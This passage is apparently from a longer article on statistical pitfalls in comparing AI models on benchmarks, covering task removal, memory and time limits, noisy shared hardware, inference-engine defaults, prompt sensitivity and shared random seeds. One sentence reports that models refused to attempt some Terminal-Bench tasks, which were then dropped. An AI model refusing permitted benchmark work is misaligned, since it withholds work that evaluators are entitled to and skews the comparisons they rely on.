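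Terminal-Bench 4.0 uses a more even-handed rule, removing a task as saturated if every model in the latest generation solves it in five attempts out of five. For any two of those models, the recorded difference on a removed task is zero, so removing it can widen the gap between their scores but cannot change the gap's sign. If A solves 80 tasks out of 100 and B solves 70, removing 20 that both always solve changes their scores to 75% and 62.5%, which widens the gap from 10 points to 12.5. Luck still has a small effect on which tasks are removed, since a model with a 90% chance of solving a task solves it five times out of five 59% of the time. Terminal-Bench tells users to run their systems again after such a change, which removes that luck from the new scores.

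The rule is less fair when applied to models outside the latest generation, because removing saturated tasks helps an older model that fails some of them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, and only two of them were saturated. It dropped two others because they had public solutions, and two more because models refused to attempt them. Dropping refused tasks helps whichever system refused more often.

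Removing easy items can leave a ranking largely unchanged. *MMGist* (2026), a test that combines images and text, cut 23,250 items to 7,262 by discarding saturated items and those that models could answer through shortcuts. The rankings of 27 models on the full and reduced sets had a correlation of 0.98, and the gap between the top five and the bottom five widened from 26.9 to 32.3 points.

Choosing tasks because models failed them can widen a gap much further. Dan and colleagues formed a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, each failed by at least two of five model families. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 96.9% to 94.9% on all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark, but by 90.2% to 58.8% on the Hard set. Both gaps are correct for the tasks they cover, and the two models are practically tied on the other 591. However, any family whose failures helped determine the 51 tasks is at a disadvantage against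 one that was not used in the selection.

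## Shared hardware and running conditions

An agent working in a terminal installs software, runs programs and waits for replies, so its score depends on the machine as well as the task. Benchmarks usually run each attempt in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and a set allowance of memory and processor time. If the agent uses too much memory, the container software kills the container and the attempt usually fails. A busy processor or a slow network delays the agent, which can make the attempt fail if it has a deadline. The inference software that runs the model can also change the text the model produces.

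### Memory limits

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. Container software has two memory settings: the amount it reserves in advance and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark specified for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that might have succeeded. The official leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allowance temporarily.

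To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified amounts to no limit at all. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same. The main results were:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times as specified | 2.1% | about 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
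| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Tripling the resources prevented crashes in 3.7% of attempts, but most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. The p-value of 0.40 doesn't rule out an effect of the extra memory on success, because a real gain of 2 points would be hard to detect. Raising the resources beyond three times the specified level reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised success by almost 4, so at least 2 points of that rise came from attempts that had previously failed without crashing. The agent now had enough memory to install large packages and run memory-intensive tests, so the generous settings made the benchmark easier as well as more reliable.

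Memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less of it. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at every memory level it tested. With five times the baseline memory, the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts.

When Anthropic repeated the Terminal-Bench experiment with its other models, more memory helped all of them, but by different amounts, so the gap between two models depends on the memory limit. In bn-fit-modify, the earlier example of fitting a statistical model, a tight limit stops only the models that start by installing large packages.

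Let h_A and h_B be the shares of items that each competitor solves only with the extra memory. Then

gap under the tight limit = gap under the generous limit − (h_A − h_B)

Suppose A scores 70% and B 60% with plenty of memory, but A needs that memory to answer 14% of the items correctly and B needs it for 2%. Under a tight memory limit, A scores 56% and B 58%, so B leads, and each ranking is correct for the machine it was measured on.

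Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both memory settings for each task and choose them so that scores under the two settings differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill limit of three times the specified amount met this standard. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the set-ups are documented and matched.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted this method. Its maintainers say they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed and then chose settings that did not affect the final scores. They also gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. The strongest models now rarely run out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Users now have to rerun their systems when resources change,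 as they do when tasks are removed.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score attempts that crash. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, excludes runs interrupted by outside failures but scores those in which the agent used up the memory. This distinction is sensible because memory crashes depend partly on how an agent works. Excluding them would remove failures mainly from the agent that uses more memory, and so bias the comparison in that agent's favour.

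### Time limits and network delay

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's harness, Gemini CLI, to 68% with Claude Code, although the models also differed between harnesses. The researchers then tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 in two harnesses with up to 32 times the standard time. Under the standard limit, it scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex than with Terminus-2, a basic harness built for the benchmark. The longer limit closed most of that gap, and it reduced the gap for the smaller GPT 5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly made the models faster, but under the standard limit it seemed to make them capable of solving many more tasks.

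Time limits can also favour one model over another. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports scores on Terminal-Bench 2 with the usual limits on time and memory and without them, using the same harness for every model. These are five of the results:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 points |
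| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | 1.8 points |

GPT-5.2-codex leads GPT-5.2 by 6.1 points with the limits and trails it by 0.9 without them. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 also change order. Most of the gains from removing the limits came from a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Based on the published error bars, the 7-point difference between the two GPT-5.2 models' gains has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so chance could explain their change in order. A paired analysis would probably be more precise, because the tasks were the same in both conditions.

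Delays outside an agent's control reduce the time it has to work on a task. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, these delays included retries and slow replies from the model's servers. Running several tasks on one machine also slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs. Testing two agents on the same machine equalizes only some of these delays, because each model usually runs on its own provider's servers. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer through its screen, warns that its times reflect server conditions during the test, which providers can change later.

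Anthropic noticed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the servers, but did not measure the effect. Such a disturbance affects many items at once, so it breaks the assumption that items are independent. Suppose that server conditions shift each competitor's score by a typical 2 points from one day to the next. In the earlier comparison of 150 items, the gap of 10 points had a standard error of 4.5 points. If A and B run on different days, the standard error becomes

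√(4.5² + 2² + 2²) = 5.3 points

and z falls from 2.24 to about 1.9. Ten times as many items would lower the standard error only to 3.2 points, because each day's shift affects every item in that day's run. The standard formulas would miss this shift, just as they miss the error that overlapping training sets share. Repeating the test on several days averages the shifts out, as Anthropic recommends. Running A and B at the same times also cancels whatever affects both equally.

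### Measuring speed on a shared machine

Interference is harder to avoid when the score is a running time, because any slowdown changes the score directly. *Conducting Repeatable Experiments in Highly Variable Cloud Computing Environments* (Abedi and Brecht, 2017) studies a month of hourly speed tests on rented Amazon machines. On one type of machine, the processor score ranged from about 116,000 to 558,000 even though the configuration never changed.

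Abedi and Brecht used these records to simulate comparisons between two identical systems. They assigned 20 consecutive trials to A and the next 20 to B, a common procedure in published research. This procedure could produce a 38% difference between the identical systems at 95% confidence. The error bars measured variation within each block of trials but did not account for changes in conditions between the blocks.

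Interleaving, which alternates the competitors, reduces this bias. Suppose a machine gradually slows down, so that eight successive trials take 101, 102 and so on up to 108 seconds, whichever program is running. In the order AAAABBBB, A averages 102.5 seconds and B 106.5, a false gap of 4 seconds. In the order ABABABAB, the averages are 104 and 105, so the false gap is 1 second.

Strict alternation can still fail if the interference is periodic. A background job that runs during every second trial could slow B each time and never A. Abedi and Brecht therefore recommend randomized interleaving, in which each round includes every competitor once, in a fresh random order. Chance can still favor one competitor in any single experiment, but no competitor has a systematic advantage. Each round serves as a block, as a test item does in the analysis of variance.

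Bulej, Horký and colleagues (2020), in *Duet Benchmarking*, run both programs at the same time instead. Each program gets one of the two virtual processor cores on a single virtual machine, and the measured operations always start together. If interference multiplies both running times by a factor g, the factor cancels out of their ratio:

(g × t_A) / (g × t_B) = t_A / t_B

The analyst calculates this ratio for every pair of operations and takes the geometric mean of the ratios. If the confidence interval for the mean includes 1, the analyst treats the programs as equally fast. This is a paired comparison on a logarithmic scale, because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms.

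Bulej and colleagues tested the method on public clouds by comparing each program with itself. Its confidence intervals were on average 5 times narrower than those from randomized interleaving for one collection of programs and 37 times narrower for another. Making an interval 5 times narrower by repeating measurements would take about 25 times as many of them.

They then shuffled the data so that each ratio combined running times from different moments, and almost all of the advantage disappeared. This is strong evidence that the advantage came from interference that affected both programs at once. Shuffling made almost no difference on a private server with no competing work, where there was little interference to cancel.

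Duet benchmarking assumes that both programs are equally sensitive to interference. Let u be the amount of interference at a given moment, and s_A and s_B the programs' sensitivities to it. If log t_A = a + s_A u and log t_B = b + s_B u, then

log t_A − log t_B = (a − b) + (s_A − s_B)u

The interference cancels only if s_A = s_B. These are plausibly equal for two versions of one program, but not for a program that mostly calculates and another that mostly reads from a disk. If other users keep the disk busy, they slow the disk-reading program far more than the calculating one, so the measured gap depends on how busy the disk was.

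The two programs can also interfere with each other. In a causal diagram, this adds arrows between the programs, so holding the machine's condition fixed no longer makes their running times independent. Bulej and colleagues give an extreme example. Program A needs 1 minute alone and program B needs 2, but each runs at a third of its normal speed while the other is running. A finishes after 3 minutes, when B has done half its work. B then runs alone and finishes one minute later. The measured ratio of B's time to A's is 4/3, although the true ratio is 2.

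In their experiments, the measured ratio stayed close to 2 on a private cloud, but on most of the public clouds the two programs slowed each other noticeably. Running the shorter program repeatedly until the longer one finishes keeps the load even. This does not help if one program takes most of a shared resource, such as the processor's cache, because the other would then look slower even if it is just as fast when run alone.

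Isolating the programs from each other reduces this problem, though some methods work better than others. In *Investigating the Impact of Isolation on Synchronized Benchmarks*, Japke, Hamdan and colleagues (2025) ran two copies of a small flight-booking service side by side while a third program generated interference. They made 24 comparisons for each isolation method, and any reported difference was a false positive. Docker containers, which many agent benchmarks also use, produced 3 false positives. Using no isolation, restricting each copy to particular processor cores, and running each copy in its own small virtual machine each produced at most 1. In the periods without added interference, Docker produced 4 or 6, depending on the statistical test. These results come from one service on one cloud, so they are a reason to test a Docker set-up with two identical programs before relying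 on it.

Randomized interleaving is safer when the systems differ greatly or need the same scarce resource, because each has the machine to itself during its turn. It needs more repetitions than duet benchmarking because conditions change between turns. Duet benchmarking works well for finding out whether a new version of a program is slower than the old one, but it cannot measure how fast either version runs alone.

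Running conditions can differ even when the runs are carefully ordered. *The Evaluation Substrate Matters* (2026) compares how fast five methods of serving language models complete the same five workflows. It repeats each combination ten times and uses the same shuffled order for every method. However, each method has only one running copy of the serving software, which handles all ten repetitions. If one copy happened to start on a slower machine, all its runs would be slower, and the error bars would not show it.

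The smallest speed difference that can be distinguished from noise varies widely between machines. *Command Once, and Self-Evolve* (InfraRSI Team, 2026) describes a system that searches for ways to speed up the training of language models. Paired timings of a training step had noise of 0.04% to 0.10% on dedicated machines but more than 6% on some shared ones. A fixed rule that accepts any improvement above 2% would reject real gains of 0.5% to 1.5% on the dedicated machines and accept random variation on those shared ones. If these figures are standard deviations, a 1% gain is at least ten times the noise on a dedicated machine, while a shared machine with 6% noise would need about 144 pairs of timings to reduce the standard error to 0.5%.

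InfraRSI therefore measures the noise on each set of machines before searching. It also retests the best candidates back to back with the original version on the same GPUs.

### Numerical precision and inference engines

Hardware can also change a model's answers even when memory and time are plentiful. At a temperature of zero, rounding can still change which next token is most likely, so the same question can get different answers.

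Many language models use BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In BF16, adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 and then 1 gives 1.0078, but adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives exactly 1, because each small number is rounded away when added to 1 on its own. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the order in which they combine the parts depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and how many questions they process together. The resulting errors are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and everything after that token may then change too. In one case reported in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), the two most likely tokens had probabilities of 46.65% and 46.64%.

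Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on the AIME'24 mathematics competition, which has only 30 problems, so this is less than three problems. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points in BF16 and 0.12 in FP32.

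These differences can grow more in agents, because each command affects what the agent sees next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the total variation in 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They ran each of the 12 combinations of three models, two harnesses and two temperatures ten times on all 500 problems. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. At temperature zero, one agent's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, with a mean of 22.3%.

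The range of ten scores overstates how much two scores typically differ. The standard deviations were 0.7 to 1.8 points, which is consistent with Wang's finding that chance contributes about 1.3 points to a single run on the same benchmark. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 2.1 points, so two runs of the same agent would differ by more than 2 points by chance about a third of the time.

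Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this variation. It also changed what the evaluators were measuring, since the DeepSWE-preview model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

Rounding differences mostly act like random noise, because they have no consistent direction. The inference engine, the program that loads a model and generates its answers, can have a much more systematic effect. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on six engines, using the same GPU, number format and prompts, with the temperature set to zero. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the model DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5% with the reference engine, Transformers, and 61.9% with Ollama.

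Much of this difference came from hidden default settings in Ollama. It penalized repeated words, and turning that off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points. It also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Neither setting had much effect on Qwen3 4B, which scored about 91% with both engines. Qwen3 4B therefore led the DeepSeek model by 12.4 points when both ran on Transformers and by 28.9 when both ran on Ollama. The comparison was biased even when the models shared an engine, because Ollama's defaults lowered the DeepSeek model's score far more than Qwen3 4B's.

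The ranking rarely changed, partly because most of the models' scores were far apart. It matched the ranking under Transformers in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark. The exception was on GPQA, a science test, where the DeepSeek model went from answering five fewer of the 198 questions correctly than Qwen3 4B to answering one more. *Attention to Detail* (2026) reports that two settings within a single engine, vLLM, changed accuracy by about as much as choosing a model of a different size.

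Pape and colleagues recommend publishing the engine's name, version and settings, along with item-by-item scores for paired tests. Among 2,257 conference papers that used locally run models and provided no code, only 36% named the engine.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, removed much of the rounding problem by fixing the order of addition. The calculations that make up most of a model's computation then gave bit-for-bit identical results on three types of GPU. They also found that the date could cause apparent differences between GPUs. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model a different prompt. Up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to get different answers on different GPUs, and the difference disappeared once they kept the date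 constant.

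## Shared prompts and instructions

Besides the date, the text around a test question includes an instruction, a required answer format, and sometimes worked examples (few-shot examples) or a system prompt that gives the model a role. In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) write a complete prompt as P(x) = I + E + x, where I is the instructions, E the examples and x the question. Most benchmarks use the same I and E for every model, but the same input may not affect every model in the same way.

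Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, give a clear example from MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations based on patients' notes. Two models, both now old, took the test under two prompts:

| Prompt given to both models | o3 Mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 34.0% | 21.0% | 13.0 points |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 34.2% | 35.3% | −1.1 points |

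o3 Mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, so it probably gained little from an instruction to do so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested without a reasoning mode, gained 14 points. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the final 1.1-point lead could be luck, but the loss of a 13-point lead could not. Both comparisons used a common prompt, and they support different conclusions.

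### The prompt's part in the variance of the gap

To see what one common prompt does to the error bar, write the score of model m on item i under prompt p as

s = μ + a_m + b_i + c_p + (ab)_mi + (ac)_mp + (bc)_ip + ε

Here μ is the overall average, and a, b and c are the effects of the model, the item and the prompt. The paired letters are interactions, the most important of which is (ac)_mp, the amount by which prompt p suits model m better or worse than it suits models in general. The last term, ε, covers everything else, including chance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) fits a model of this kind, with further terms for the sampling temperature.

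Suppose A and B answer the same n items under each of the same P prompts. Subtracting B's mean score from A's cancels μ, b, c and (bc), which are the same for both. The gap that remains is a_A − a_B plus three averages: the difference in (ab) over items, the difference in (ac) over prompts, and the difference in ε over all combinations. If the interactions and residuals are independent, with the same variances for both models, then

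Var(gap) = 2σ_ab²/n + 2σ_ac²/P + 2σ_ε²/(nP)

The middle term does not contain n, so adding items cannot reduce it. If σ_ac is 2 points, this term contributes a standard deviation of √(2 × 2²) = 2.8 points to the gap when a single prompt is used, however long the test is. Using ten prompts reduces that to 0.9 points.

In the worked comparison, the difference between the two scores had a variance of 0.30 per item. Adding a prompt-by-model effect of 2 points gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

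| Items | Standard error ignoring prompts | True standard error, one prompt | True standard error, items split among ten prompts | 95% intervals that contain the true gap, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1,500 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 62% |
| 15,000 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 24% |

The "true gap" here is the average over all the prompts an evaluator might have chosen. The usual interval becomes less reliable as the test grows, because it narrows around the gap for one prompt. Splitting the items among ten prompts, and giving both models the same prompt on each item, removes most of the problem without extra runs.

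Messing found that coverage fell as the number of pairs grew when language models judged 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. With one judge and one wording of the judging prompt, nominal 95% intervals contained the average over all judges and wordings reasonably often at 100 pairs but only 78% of the time at 2,000. Some of that shortfall comes from the choice of judge. Wang lists prompt formatting as a possible source of prediction noise, but repeated runs under one prompt neither measure that noise nor average it out.

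Psychologists have long known about this mistake. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) traces the warning to a 1973 article by Clark on the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", in which researchers test people on a few words and draw conclusions about language in general. This is a fallacy only if the words are meant to represent other words. Likewise, if a company will always use one prompt, that prompt's effect is part of the gap the company wants to measure, and the middle term of the variance drops out.

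### How much the wording matters

The size of σ_ac has to be measured. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in eight well-known benchmarks without changing the correct answers. They added typing errors, split words, padded prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, inserted extra context and paraphrased the text. Judges found that 99.8% of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information.

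On the six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful change to words lowered every model's accuracy by a similar amount, from 6.5 to 9.4 points. The most harmful padding lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.8 points but Llama 3.1 8B's by 21.6. In the formula, changes to words act mostly through c, which cancels from the gap, while padding acts largely through (ac), which does not. The rankings fit this reading. Among six open-weight models tested without few-shot examples, the original ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 to 0.67 with the ranking after padding with quotation marks or newlines, compared with 0.87 to 0.91 after splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. Across all types of change, a single alteration changed the order of the six models in 63% of cases.

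Romanou and colleagues also found that changes in the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in each model's right-or-wrong results for most open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These shares are upper bounds, because each model answered each version of the prompt only once and some of the variation may be chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that single answers can exaggerate the effect of a prompt in this way. A large share also does not necessarily mean that the gap between models' scores is unstable, since a new wording that turns 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right leaves a model's total unchanged.

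Other experiments found smaller effects. On MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, Messing found that average accuracy under four wordings ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%, and that the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the required form of the answer. That is reasonable, but the exclusion affects the result far more than any difference among the other four wordings.

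Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models under 12 prompt templates. On the science test ARC-Challenge, the usual scoring method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the answer options. With it, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged Gemma's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

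This is strong evidence that a scoring method can create a prompt-by-model interaction, since a required format penalizes only the models that don't follow it. Scoring doesn't explain all the instability, however. On GPQA, which is harder, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. A language-model judge also isn't always necessary. On the mathematics test MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's.

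Prompt effects usually look small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but large compared with the gaps between models ranked next to each other. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst of 15 models. In the middle of the ranking, where scores were close, a change of 0.01 to 0.02 was enough to move a model several places.

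Averaging over many prompts makes a ranking much steadier. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed 15 models' answers to 5,700 MMLU questions under 100 prompts each. They calculated error bars for the same mean gaps in three ways. When they treated all 570,000 question-and-prompt combinations as independent, the models were clearly separated, but this method ignores the links between answers that share a question, subject or prompt. When they treated the 100 prompts as the sample, the ranking was also stable. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, it was not, and three models could plausibly have been fourth. The smaller number of subjects does not explain the difference, because a random subset of 57 prompts gave the same result as all 100. For MMLU, the choice of subjects therefore creates more uncertainty than the choice of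 prompts, provided that the evaluator averages over many prompts. By the formula, the standard deviation from wording would be ten times as large with a single prompt as with 100.

The interaction appears to be larger for agents, whose harness supplies instructions, tool descriptions and rules for what the model sees at each step. Messing counts each harness as a different prompt and estimates, from 17 models and six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, that σ_ac is 3.5 points. If two models share one harness, the interaction would then give the gap between their scores a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5 = 4.9 points. The leaderboard's own intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remain separated when the intervals account for the harness. *How good is your harness?* also found that choosing the best harness for this benchmark raises scores about as much as choosing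 the best model, and that some harnesses work better with some models than with others.

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The harness and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variance in scores, and no harness was best in every case. With Gemma 4 26B, for example, OpenAI's Codex harness scored 0.77 on finding facts in long patient histories, while the Hermes harness scored 0.57. On clinical calculations, Hermes scored 0.13 and Codex 0.09, a difference about as large as the variation between runs.

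### When a whole pass shares a prompt

A prompt that suits a model can help it on many questions at once, which links its results on different questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for such links within single models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model made 30 to 100 complete passes through a set of questions. The model's knowledge is the same on every pass, so if it draws each answer independently, a right answer to one question should not help predict whether it answers another correctly on the same pass.

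Ali calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across passes and then the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table, which is a measure of how strongly questions vary together. If N questions all have correlation κ with one another, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + (N − 1)κ, so many weak links can add up to a visible effect. Chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about

(1 + √(questions / passes))²

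For 173 questions and 100 passes, this limit is 5.36. These are the results on MMLU for two models, counting only the questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong:

| Model | What changed from pass to pass and was the same for all questions | Limit from chance | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Nothing | 5.36 | 4.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | Few-shot examples | 6.89 | 11.31 |
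| Qwen2.5 7B | Nothing | 2.74 | 2.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Few-shot examples | 3.86 | 4.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random seed | 2.69 | 10.00 |

All 12 runs with independent draws stayed below the limit, and all three runs with a shared seed or shared examples exceeded it. In simulations, the test always detected a correlation of about 0.025 spread over 173 questions, but it usually missed correlations confined to nine questions. The independent runs could therefore contain small clusters of correlated questions, although nothing in their design would create any.

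Llama 3 8B tended to copy letters from the examples. When more of the five examples had answer B, the model answered B more often throughout the pass. Its number of correct answers per pass had 1.51 times the variance expected from independent answers, so a standard error based on independence would be about 19% too small. Qwen2.5 7B did not copy the letters, but its results were more alike on passes that had an example in common. A shared seed pushed its answers towards the same letter, which helped on questions where that letter was right and hurt on the others. These gains and losses cancelled, so the number of correct answers per pass showed no excess variation.

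Suppose that A and B are tested with the same few-shot examples but separate random draws. Their scores are conditionally independent given the item and the examples. But if the examples are treated as one set among many that the evaluator might have chosen, the score differences on different items are not independent, because a set that suits A better than B tends to raise A's score relative to B's on every item.

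In effect, the whole test becomes one cluster. If σ_ac is 2 points, the differences on any two items of the worked comparison have a correlation of only 8/3,008, or about 0.0027. By the earlier formula for clusters, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, this correlation multiplies the variance of the gap by 1.4 for 150 items and by about 41 for 15,000. As with changing server conditions, the paired standard error does not include this increase, and an evaluator can detect it only by repeating the test with other examples.

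The order of the answer options, which affected the two Mistral models in opposite ways, is also part of the format. Ali found that Llama 3.2 1B chose A in 81% of its replies to 500 MMLU questions. It was accurate when the correct option was A and did worse than random guessing when it wasn't. Among 24 models, the strongest pattern in the results beyond overall skill followed the letter of the correct answer. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern still followed the letter and hardly followed the question. Each letter was correct nearly equally often, so this preference barely changed average scores, but it made unrelated questions look as if they required the same knowledge. Counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right with the correct answer in each of the four positions removes most of the benefit of guessing a favourite letter.

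### One common prompt or the best prompt for each system

If a prompt suits some models better than others, an evaluator can give every model the same prompt or adapt the prompt to each one. Sadjoli and colleagues call these approaches model-centric and application-centric. They tested five models from 2024 on eight data sets, first with a common prompt and then with instructions that an automatic optimizer had tuned for each model. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Five models form ten pairs, so on average, about six pairs kept their order and four changed.

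Some of those changes may be due to chance, because Sadjoli and colleagues ran the optimizer only once for each model and data set. GPT-4o also supplied the feedback for every prompt, and its suggestions may have suited some models better than others. Aali and colleagues give confidence intervals and report smaller changes. With the best of five prompting methods, average accuracy rose by 6 points and the ranking changed on five of seven benchmarks, but o3 Mini stayed first overall. Their optimizers never used the test items. Choosing the best method by its test score favours lucky results, but this adds little to the gain, because step-by-step reasoning alone accounted for 5.7 of the 6 points.

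The two approaches can disagree even with perfect measurement. Suppose a model's scores under different prompts follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of ten prompts scores about 1.54σ above the model's average. If A leads B by 4 points on average, with σ = 1 for A and σ = 4 for B, picking the best of ten prompts for each model adds 1.5 points to A's score and 6.2 to B's, so B leads by about 0.6. A is the better choice for people who write their own prompts without much testing, and B is slightly better for a company that will tune one prompt and use it for months.

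A leaderboard for general users should therefore average over a sample of common prompts and publish the spread of scores. A company choosing a model for one application should tune the prompt for each candidate, with equal effort and on data separate from the test. Tuning the prompt for one candidate while leaving the other with a default biases the gap between them.

Benchmarks that let developers choose their own prompts are prone to this bias. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, with about 40 prompts on each of 11 data sets. Giving one model its best prompts and the others their defaults raised it from fifth place to third. With its best prompts against the others' worst, any of the six could come first, including the one that normally came last. Most of the models'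 published scores were above the median for the prompts tested. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

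## Shared random seeds, ties and win rates

Even when two models receive the same prompt, their outputs differ partly by chance, because each model samples its tokens at random. An evaluator can pair the models on this randomness, as well as on test items, by using the same random numbers for both. This technique is called common random numbers. Engineers who simulate two checkout layouts for a supermarket, for example, often send the same random stream of customers through both, so that both layouts face the same busy hours.

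### The same noise in both models

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. The Gumbel-max rule selects each token with exactly the probability the model gives it. It draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed Gumbel distribution, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. Each model has its own random numbers in independent generation, while coupled generation uses the same ones for both models, which in practice means starting both runs from the same seed.

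Suppose one model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, while another has probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Let g be the random number for "no" minus the one for "yes". The first model answers "no" when g exceeds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and the second when g exceeds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the models share the same random numbers, they disagree only when g falls between these values, which happens 10% of the time. They would disagree 46% of the time if each drew its own random numbers.

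Coupling does not change how often either model gives any particular answer, so their conditional means and the expected gap stay the same. The variance of the gap does change. If C is the average covariance of the residuals across items, then for one item

Var(s_A − s_B) with shared noise = Var(s_A − s_B) with separate noise − 2C

Corvelo Benz and colleagues write this identity with the covariance of the scores, which is correct for a single prompt. When items vary in difficulty, C must be the residual covariance, because item difficulty already makes scores covary across separate runs on the same items.

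In the worked comparison of 150 items, suppose every item has only two possible answers. With shared noise, B is right only when A is too. Both are right on 90% of easy items instead of 85.5%, and on 30% of hard items instead of 13.5%. C is the average of these increases, 0.045 and 0.165, which is 0.105. The variance of the difference falls from 0.30 to 0.09, and the standard error of the gap falls from 4.5 points to 2.4. With shared noise, a test of 45 items would be as precise as the original test of 150.

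Coupling means running both systems on a question with the same random seed, so that their answers are no longer conditionally independent given the question. The error bar should therefore be computed from the paired differences. Each question should get a new seed, because reusing one would make the answers to different questions dependent.

### How much coupling saves

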